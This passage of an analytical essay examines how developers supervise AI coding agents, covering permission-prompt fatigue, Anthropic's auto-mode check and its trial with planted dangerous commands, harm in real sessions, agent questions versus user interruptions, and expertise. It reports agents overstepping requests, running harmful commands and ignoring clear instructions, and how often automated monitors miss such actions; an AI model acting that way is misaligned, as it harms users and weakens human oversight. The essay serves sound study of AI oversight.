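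Some people do want to be asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. The preference was much stronger in an experiment with people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Those participants had only 18 actions to supervise, though, and people who see that many prompts every morning may choose differently.

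Users' choices among settings with fewer prompts could help distinguish trust from fatigue. If two settings prompt equally often, someone who was only tired of prompts should prefer the one with an automated check, while someone who fully trusts the agent has little reason to want that check. Some evidence points toward fatigue. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Within OpenAI, an automated reviewer covered most usage of the Codex desktop app by the end of April 2026.

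On the other hand, shell allow-rules were still spreading in Claude Code in June, three months after auto mode launched. That may only mean that auto mode hadn't reached everyone. According to the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic first offered it as a preview to Team plan customers. Much better evidence would be records of which setting bypass users moved to once they had access to auto mode, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

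### The trial with planted dangerous commands

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by planting some in what it presented as a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and unconnected to their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

Each tester worked with the agent and answered its permission prompts. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

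The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
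| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands (943), compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

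Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. If the testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179, 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. Most testers were therefore approving dangerous commands before the session could tire them. They may have brought the habit from their everyday work, found the commands hard to read, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

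That last assumption would be sensible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were there to finish a paid task. Developers working on their own company's database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of such commands, although nobody knows how many more.

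Yet people with no personal stake don't always approve everything. Participants in Yan's experiment also had nothing to lose, and one group had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The group approved those seven only 40.3% of the time, or 32% excluding one fairly innocuous action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

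The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's participants saw far more unwanted actions in far fewer prompts, which may have made them more careful. They also read plain descriptions of what each action would do, while Anthropic's testers had to judge commands. Still, the difference in results makes it plausible that clearer prompts would help.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on every action, but they still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. This isn't a clean test of fatigue, because the prompts they saw depended on the rules they had chosen, and Yan recruited some of that group later than the others.

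Anthropic's trial also leaves out how often the testers refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking everything. Anthropic had reported in March that auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. In the same report, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what an employee asked for. Anthropic called the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

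The software developer Simon Willison, who often writes about AI tools, accepted Anthropic's argument that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe. He also pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Auto mode outperformed people who caught almost nothing, so the trial can't show how it compares with an attentive reviewer.

### Harm in real sessions

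Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. In May and June 2026, it took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

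Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the trial, this comparison involves real projects, where mistakes have consequences. But users chose their own setting, and those working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. Their sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if the prompts were preventing some. Anthropic also doesn't say how many manual sessions had broad allow-rules, which could have let a harmful command run without a prompt.

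The percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind. If it flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and about 7 auto mode sessions per 100,000, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses once auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. There is no particular reason to think they are, but Anthropic could settle this by publishing the two flagging rates.

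Anthropic makes both the agent and the automated check, and it published these results to justify a change to its product. Its conclusion that prompts work badly for many users is still believable, because it matches what developers say in independent surveys. But the size of auto mode's advantage needs confirmation from someone else.

### The change of default

When Claude Code made auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, it switched users who had never chosen a default and notified them. Users who had chosen another setting might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch, and defaults set by an administrator did not change. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team customers for the extra computation that auto mode's check uses. For large organisations, auto mode remained optional at first, and the default was to change later. In late October, Anthropic said it would make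 auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and Team plans.

This makes later usage figures much weaker evidence of what people want. The approval rate for prompts could change sharply without anyone changing how they respond to them. Suppose 100 users see equal numbers of prompts, and 90 of them approve 99% while the other ten, who read carefully, approve 80%. The overall approval rate is about 97%. If only the ten careful readers switch back to manual approval after the change, the measured rate drops to 80%.

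Allow-rules also become less informative, because auto mode ignores the very broad ones. The most useful new figures would be the share of users who try auto mode and then go back to manual approval and the share who decline the one-time offer to switch, but Anthropic has published neither.

Cursor made Auto-review, its automated check, the default for new users in June 2026. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of conversations in that mode are interrupted at all. Existing users can turn it on in the settings, but some switched less deliberately. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Paul_Boudreaux complained that a permission prompt had come with an "Enable Auto-review" box already ticked. Approving that one command with the box ticked also changed the setting for all future work, even though this user had chosen to manually approve anything not on a list of permitted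 commands. A Cursor employee replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user objected to the same box because they relied on the list for tight control over terminal commands.

Two complaints can't show how many users felt this way, but they do show that some Cursor users who appeared to choose Auto-review may only have meant to approve one command.

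GitHub Copilot users can also choose how much to approve. In spring 2026 GitHub introduced three levels for each session, called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In the current version, users must confirm a warning the first time they select a level with fewer prompts, according to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Selecting one is therefore more deliberate than leaving a pre-ticked box alone, so figures on who does so would be useful. GitHub doesn't appear to have published any, or any approval rates to compare with Claude Code's 97%.

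## How often do coding agents ask, and how often do users step in?

Even with permission prompts turned off, a coding agent can still ask clarifying questions, and the developer can still interrupt it. Results from two large datasets differ on which happens more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, at least on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, their public collection of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupt Claude Code slightly more often than it asks them questions.

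Anthropic describes an agent that limits its own autonomy when it is unsure, while Baumann and colleagues describe one that seldom asks and leaves users to catch its mistakes.

### Why Claude Code stops, and why users stop it

Anthropic compared 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by task complexity. Claude's questions and users' interruptions were both more common on harder tasks, but questions increased faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

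Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The pattern could also arise because complex tasks involve more decisions. An agent that asked about one decision in fifty, chosen at random, would also ask more often on complex tasks. Better evidence that Claude senses its uncertainty would be that it asks at points where it would otherwise have gone wrong.

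Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| :--- | ---: | :--- | ---: |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
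| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13% of the agent's stops. The agent stopped far more often to ask the user to choose between possible approaches.

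If the agent had asked the right question first, users might not have needed to step in with missing context or corrections. A question would have done little to prevent most of the other interruptions. Some users stopped Claude because it was slow, and 14% had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves, so these last were not really complaints. The five listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, leaving nearly a third unexplained.

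### What SWE-chat shows

By September 2026, SWE-chat contained nearly 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. To compare their results with Anthropic's, Baumann and colleagues looked only at Claude Code sessions and split them by whether the human, the agent or both wrote the committed code.

Claude Code asked a question in 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on the group. Users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or roughly 15 pushback messages for every question the agent asked. Interruptions and pushback together came to 50.2%.

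The agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions, a style often called vibe coding. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with Anthropic's median of 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

The first version of the dataset, from April, gave quite different rates. Claude Code asked questions in only 1.4% of turns, and users pushed back after 39%. Baumann and colleagues now report that all three rates stayed fairly steady from January to September. If so, the question rate probably doubled because the newly added developers differ from the first ones or because the counting changed, rather than because the agent's behaviour changed. Differences in developers or counting could also produce a large gap between SWE-chat and Anthropic's data.

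### Why the two datasets disagree

The interruption rates are fairly close. Anthropic's figure is 5% of turns for newcomers and about 9% for more experienced users, compared with 3.5–5.2% in SWE-chat. Anthropic's question rate on complex tasks is presumably above 5%, since questions outnumber interruptions there, and that is well over SWE-chat's 3%. The two sources therefore differ mostly in how often the agent asks. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising.

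The number of turns can't explain why the ranking reverses, because both rates are per turn. This matters because users didn't type some of SWE-chat's "user" messages. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the opening messages of more than 6,000 SWE-chat sessions and kept only 718 requests after removing text generated by other tools, pasted output from language models and ordinary conversation. If half of all SWE-chat turns began with machine-written text and contained no questions or interruptions, the rates for the remaining turns would double, to about 6% for questions and 7–10% for interruptions. Users would still stop the work more often than the agent does.

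Whether agents ask more often than users interrupt could depend on what counts as a question. Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for test results and passwords, which an agent can easily write as ordinary text at the end of a reply. SWE-chat illustrates an agent's stop with AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that presents the user with a set of options. A count based on that tool would miss questions in ordinary text. Offering a choice and clarifying a request account for 48% of the stops in Anthropic's data. If agents used the tool only for those purposes, and the same share applied to SWE-chat, its 3.1% would correspond to about 6.5% of turns for stops of every kind, which is more than its interruption rate.

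Anthropic's method could also err in the other direction. An agent often ends a finished job with a question such as "Would you like me to add tests?", which a language model might label as a request for clarification or as a courtesy. Anthropic's researchers can't read the sessions to check how Claude labeled these questions. SWE-chat's transcripts are public, so anyone could count the questions in the agent's closing messages.

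Plan approvals are hard to classify as either the agent asking or the user stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that the Plan setting may affect its results but doesn't say whether a plan approval counts as a request for clarification. In SWE-chat, presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. But an agent normally waits for an answer after presenting a plan, so some of these "interruptions" may be plan rejections.

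If all the stops at a finished plan counted as the agent's, an interruption rate of 4.5% and a question rate of 3.1% would both become about 3.8%. Agents in SWE-chat also presented about one plan for every three uses of the question tool. Counting accepted plans as well would raise the agent's rate to roughly 4.2%, slightly above the users' rate.

The two studies also cover different mixes of work. Anthropic's claim concerns complex tasks, while SWE-chat's main rates average over all tasks, including quick requests to explain code. Baumann and colleagues separated prompts by activity and found that agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns for writing code and 2.7% of turns for understanding or testing it. The 6.8% rate is higher than the interruption rate in any of their three groups. But users also interrupt more when the agent is writing code, so agents may not ask more often than users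 interrupt even then. The two datasets could still agree about complex tasks. Researchers could test this by grading SWE-chat sessions for complexity, as Anthropic did with its own sessions.

The effect of dates is harder to rule out. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and the logging tool behind SWE-chat launched publicly on 10 February 2026, eight days before Anthropic published. The two sets of sessions therefore hardly overlap, and users were running different models for much of the time. SWE-chat's steady rates suggest that time alone makes little difference, but they provide almost no evidence about 2025. Only Anthropic could repeat its analysis on later sessions.

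The users differ too. SWE-chat's sessions come from 589 people, an average of about 30 sessions each, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Readers can recalculate the rates without that repository, but SWE-chat doesn't show how developers who keep their logs private behave. The abandoned sessions missing from the collection probably contain more interruptions than average, so including them would widen the disagreement.

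The results most likely differ because the studies count questions differently, since small changes in the counting rules can reverse SWE-chat's ranking. If so, the datasets give little reason to think that either agents or users stop the work more often.

### Would users have preferred a question first?

Pushback is far more common than either kind of stop, so how to interpret it matters more than the ranking. Baumann and colleagues conclude that "autonomy is outpacing oversight". On their reading, agents are gaining independence faster than they are learning when to seek guidance, and users compensate by correcting them. An agent that asked more often would spare its users some of those corrections.

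Many users may instead prefer to see a result first. Reacting to a finished page can be easier than answering questions about one that doesn't exist yet. The median turn lasts 20 seconds, so a wrong attempt may also take no more of the user's time than a question would, though this isn't true of a turn that lasts an hour.

SWE-chat's trends only partly fit the first reading. The share of vibe coding sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, while interruptions and pushback per turn stayed about the same. Users have therefore kept objecting as agents write more of the code. But if each turn now produces more code that ends up in the project, there are fewer objections per line of that code.

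Baumann and colleagues also count changes of mind as pushback, so the 46% pushback rate isn't the agent's failure rate. For example, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. Their classifier agreed with human judgement on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. At that accuracy, the true rate could be anywhere from 25%, if every error was a false alarm, to 67%, if every error was a miss.

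*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which draws partly on SWE-chat, uses a stricter test. It counts an episode only when quotations from the session support the claim that the agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. The rate in command-line sessions is about 5 episodes per 100 user turns. One episode can include several messages of pushback, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between 5 and 46, so much of the pushback in SWE-chat is probably ordinary steering.

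The causes of these episodes show how much a question from the agent could have helped. A language model, which matched expert labels 72% of the time, could assign more than one cause to each episode.

| Cause, as a share of command-line episodes | | Would a question have helped? |
| :--- | ---: | :--- |
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 48.5% | Probably not, since the user had already said what they wanted |
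| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 22.9% | Unknown |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 11.2% | Often |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 9.6% | Sometimes, though reading more files might do as well |

Asking a question could have prevented at most about a third of the episodes, and that assumes it would have prevented every one with an ambiguous instruction or an unknown cause. In some episodes, the developer was complaining about check-ins, because the agent kept asking for confirmation after being told not to.

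Questions look more useful when the agent misunderstood what the developer wanted. This happened in about a quarter of all episodes, including those inside code editors. In 44% of these misunderstandings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when a short question would have established that the developer wanted separate numbered pages.

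Developers often leave such gaps. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of the opening requests they kept stated only the problem, sometimes with a little extra context. Only about 5% explained what the user wanted to happen or why. When the researchers added the desired behaviour to bug reports, coding models fixed about 8 percentage points more of the bugs. The agents in those tests received the information without asking for it, so the result shows that the missing details matter, but not that agents would ask for the right ones.

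Other requests don't exist until the work is under way. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from recorded coding sessions. In 23 of the 58 tasks used to compare models, the real user had made a request only because something came up along the way, such as a failing test, so a question at the start could not have drawn it out. Requests about appearance may be similar, because people often can't say what they want a page to look like until they see one. In SWE-chat, work on user interfaces has one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%.

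These examples make both readings plausible for different tasks, but recorded sessions can't show what a particular user would have preferred. If a user objects to an agent's change, the log doesn't show how they would have responded if the agent had asked first. They might have answered gladly, or told the agent to get on with it.

*SWE-WhatIf* addresses part of this problem by replaying sessions with new agents and having a simulated user respond to what each one does. Agents were scored on success and on how many messages the simulated user had to send. On 52 of 89 tasks, agents told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to scored better than agents told to repeat them, and on 23 they scored worse. The replay shows that avoiding those actions helps, but because the agents knew the objections in advance, it doesn't show whether users would have tolerated the questions needed to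 discover those objections.

An experiment outside programming shows why less pushback isn't necessarily a good sign. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, while the other half got a recommendation immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

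People who had answered questions were more satisfied and asked for changes in 40% of cases, compared with 54% for the others. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, perhaps because they assumed the assistant had understood those parts.

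The effect may be weaker in programming because developers can run code and see it fail. But if it carries over at all, a coding agent that asked more questions could get less pushback without doing better work.

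## Do people who know the task better give the agent more freedom?

Someone who knows exactly how a password reset should work leaves an agent less to ask about, but may still check its work closely. The tenure figures for Claude Code can't show whether people who know the task better give the agent more freedom, because the figures measure experience with the tool, and an experienced user may know little about the task.

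In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic classes a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, as a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at the end of the month. People who have used the agent longer use auto-approve more, but we can't infer from that whether the engineer would use it for Rust or the accountant for Python.

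### Experts get more work from each message

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse.

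A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. A session was in trouble if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts at the same thing. A session counted as abandoned if it hit trouble, failed and produced no code.

| | Novices | Higher ratings |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
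| Agent actions per user message | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per user message | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Much of the gap in actions comes from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions per message. That compounds to about 41% more actions per message for an expert than for a novice on comparable work (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

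The controls for month and model are useful because people's requests changed as models improved. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that high-complexity messages from Cursor users at 500 companies grew 68% between July 2025 and March 2026, while low-complexity ones grew 22%. But Anthropic did not control for how long people had used the agent. Anthropic concluded in its study of the Claude.ai chat product that long-standing users had developed habits that get more out of Claude, so some of the 41% may reflect practice with the agent.

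The abandonment rates are more relevant to check-ins than the action counts. Anthropic suggests that expertise is valuable partly because it helps people steer an agent back on course. When Claude Code stops, it is most often to offer a choice between approaches. A novice may have no basis for choosing, so the people who most need check-ins may be the least able to use them.

However, novices and experts get stuck on different problems. Anthropic estimates that the work in experts' troubled sessions is worth about twice as much as the work in novices' troubled sessions. Sessions with harder problems are more difficult to rescue, but people also have more reason to persist with them, so this difference could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic compared sessions of similar estimated value, which should remove some of the bias.

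### Clearer instructions or more tolerance?

Actions per message is a poor measure of how much freedom a user has given an agent. Clicking on a permission prompt doesn't count as sending a message, so someone who approves 12 actions one at a time gets the same score as someone who auto-approves all 12.

Suppose the accountant and a colleague who has never reconciled accounts need the same script, and the agent takes 24 actions to write it for each of them. The accountant lists all the rules at the start and later sends one correction, so the agent averages 12 actions per message. The colleague asks the agent to make two spreadsheets match, then adds a rule whenever the output looks wrong. The colleague sends five messages in total, so the average is just under five actions per message. Both keep permission prompts on throughout. The accountant gets 2.5 times as many actions per message without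 allowing the agent any more autonomy, and settles more of the details in advance.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industrial trial, fits this explanation. On two days, robotics developers, most of them new to agents, did programming tasks with and without one. Overall, the agent didn't help them finish more tasks or finish sooner. Work with the agent matched or beat unaided work on both days for only one task, which involved generating a matrix of robot movements. The researchers concluded that the agent was most useful when developers could specify precisely what they wanted and the remaining work was mostly writing code. They also considered the developers' inexperience with agents a major factor in the poor results, so knowing the task wasn't enough.

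Some long runs come from precise instructions, but others come from users who leave the planning to the agent. This is much closer to what people usually mean by giving it freedom. In Anthropic's data, Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

Anthropic could report permission settings and interruptions for each level of expertise to show whether experts get longer runs because they give clearer instructions or because they tolerate more autonomy. If experts and novices use the same settings and experts still get longer runs, their instructions are the more likely cause. If experts turn off permission prompts more often on comparable tasks, their tolerance probably contributes too.

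### The trouble with rating users from their transcripts

Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts Anthropic used to measure actions and success. One signal of expertise was how precise the user's directions were, and precise directions probably produce longer runs whoever writes them. The finding that experts get more work per message may therefore mostly reflect the precision of their messages.

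Another problem with the success rates is that the outcome can affect the expertise rating that is supposed to help explain it. Suppose two equally knowledgeable people make the same request, and by chance the agent succeeds for one and goes wrong for the other. The second person repeats the request, asks what an error means and accepts corrections from Claude, and so looks less expert by the end. Random rating errors would tend to make the gap between novices and experts look smaller than it is, but errors of this kind would make it look larger.

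Anthropic's validation doesn't rule this out. Its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but the stronger model could misread a confused exchange in the same way. In August 2026, after letting outside researchers use its tool for analysing conversations, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's judgements are sensitive to how a researcher words the question, and that the resulting errors are hard to catch.

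Anthropic could improve the study by rating expertise from the user's first message alone, before anything has gone wrong. It would be even better to compare the same person on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, such as the senior engineer working in their usual language and in Rust. That would need a different sample, since this one averages fewer than two sessions per person.

### Years of experience and accepted code

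Years of work experience are a cruder measure of expertise, but they don't depend on how a session turned out. Sarkar found that Cursor users accept about 6% more of the agent's code with each standard deviation of work experience. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that the study covered 86,665 developers, that one standard deviation was 6.6 years, and that the pattern persisted when Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. The increase is relative to the average, so if developers accepted half of the agent's edits on average, those with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53%.

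For each additional standard deviation of experience, developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. People who planned first had higher acceptance rates. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that experienced developers get usable code partly because they work out what they want beforehand.

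Autocomplete shows the opposite pattern, with Schulz reporting that junior developers were more likely than senior ones to accept suggestions from Tab, Cursor's tool for completing code as the user types. A developer using Tab has already begun the line and only has to judge the ending, whereas an agent needs a description of the whole job. In a passage quoted in LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar suggests that agents may shift programming from typing code to instructing agents and evaluating their output.

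A developer may accept an edit only after reading every line, so accepting code isn't the same as giving an agent freedom. A high acceptance rate also doesn't always indicate expertise. Designers in the same study accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, perhaps because they asked for simpler things or were less able to see what was wrong. Someone with a long career may also be new to a particular task, like the engineer learning Rust.

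### Experienced developers keep a close watch

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how closely people check an agent when they know the task. They watched 13 developers work on tasks of their own choosing for 45 minutes each, and surveyed another 99. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience.

Nine of the 13 developers were working within their expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, set requirements and let the agent lead the implementation. They didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results, and two of them stopped it from installing extra software packages. The remaining developer, also on an unfamiliar task, wrote the code personally and used the agent to explain how the system fitted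 together.

In this small group, the developers who knew the task best gave the agent the least freedom over the code. They may have read more of the code because someone who knows a codebase can check a change quickly and notice when it breaks a convention. A newcomer may learn more by running the program.

Familiarity made little difference to how much work the developers handed over at a time. Huang and colleagues counted the steps the agent carried out per message, and the median developer assigned 1.8. In their figures, the nine developers on familiar tasks averaged about 2.2 steps and the four on unfamiliar tasks about 2.0. Individual developers differed more than the two groups did, ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 among the nine. Two developers had built plans of more than 70 steps with the agent, but neither let it carry out more than six at once.

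Respondents were similarly cautious in the survey. They mostly considered agents suitable for following a well-defined plan (28 to 2) but unsuitable for high-level planning (23 to 13), and nobody thought agents could work completely autonomously.

The study included no inexperienced developers, so it can't show that experience itself makes people more careful. Participants also explained their work aloud to researchers, which probably encouraged them to check more than usual. They used agents from autumn 2025, and Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may have reduced the need for line-by-line review since then.

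### Handing over execution while keeping direction

Anthropic's long runs and these developers' small steps seem to conflict largely because the two studies count different things. Huang and colleagues count each instruction, such as adding a button, as a step. Anthropic counts each action the agent takes to carry out an instruction, such as opening a file or running a test. If a step takes six actions, a developer who gives the agent two steps at a time gets 12 actions per message, the same as Anthropic's experts.

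In Anthropic's analysis, Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A person can leave most execution decisions to the agent and still review all of them.

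A study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, had similar results. According to Anthropic, the lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Claude did the classifying in this study too, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

The 70% and 20% are averages for all users, so they don't show whether experts keep more of the planning than novices do. The other two studies do cover experienced developers. In Sarkar's study, the more experienced developers planned first more often. Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers, 11 of whom controlled the design of new features, mostly by writing the plan themselves. These findings suggest that experts let the agent carry out the work but still decide what it should do, not that they want fewer chances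 to check the work.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on what developers say they would accept. They asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle, then graded the written answers by how much autonomy they gave AI. Most developers accepted AI producing work as long as they oversaw it. Whether they would also let AI make the decisions, with their own sign-off optional, depended on the task.

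Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. Developers were also more willing to let AI make decisions in demanding work, but less willing in work they enjoyed and identified with. People often identify with what they are good at, so expertise could make delegation both easier and less welcome. The study didn't test how well each developer understood a task, so none of these results isolates the effect of task expertise.

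### Preferring the agent while understanding less

People who let an agent write their code may end up knowing less about the code they are supposed to supervise. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students in *(Im)Paired Programming*. Each student took a quiz on web programming, then had up to 50 minutes to build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

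The agent group finished faster and built more accurate games, but then did substantially worse on unannounced questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in those about what would happen if the code changed.

The students then had to add features to their games, this time with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot group did better.

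When students used the agent, those who had done badly on the opening quiz built games as accurate as those of the strongest students, but they understood their own games less well. A working program is therefore poor evidence that its user could supervise the agent's next change.

How students reviewed the agent's edits may also have affected how well they understood their code. The six who let edits through automatically answered 62% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the opening quiz (71% against 60%), so skill may account for part of the difference. They still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user did.

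The agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Students in the chatbot group rated their preference for an agent on new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 4.1 for being able to switch between the two.

The students may have preferred autonomy partly because the researchers had deliberately restricted the chatbot, which one student called "totally useless". They were also making a small game for course credit and had little reason to care how it worked a month later. An experiment on check-ins would give everyone the same agent and vary how often it stopped to check in. Balepur and colleagues also tested understanding after a single session, so they can't show whether months of delegation erode a developer's skill.

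How much the loss of understanding matters depends on what the user has to supervise. The accountant in Anthropic's example can check a script against the month-end figures without reading any Python, and could answer a clarifying question about reconciliation rules better than most programmers. Users outside software occupations reached verified success in 29% of their code-producing sessions, compared with 34% for people in software, so knowledge of the problem seems to help a lot.

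Judging a permission prompt for a shell command requires different knowledge. The accountant may not know whether the command will delete the ledger, and couldn't tell from correct month-end totals that the script had also sent the accounts to an outside server. Programmers are better able to spot such problems if they look, but Wu and colleagues found that many developers who carefully review an agent's code approve its actions without close review.

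## Do users want more check-ins when more is at stake?

Developers say they want an agent to consult them before it touches anything important, such as production code, and most say they review risky requests more closely than routine ones. Yet developers who work on safety-critical systems report approving more of an agent's actions without close review than other developers do. When the stakes are high enough, many people would rather do the job themselves than have the agent check in, so demand for check-ins doesn't simply rise with the stakes.

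### What developers ask for

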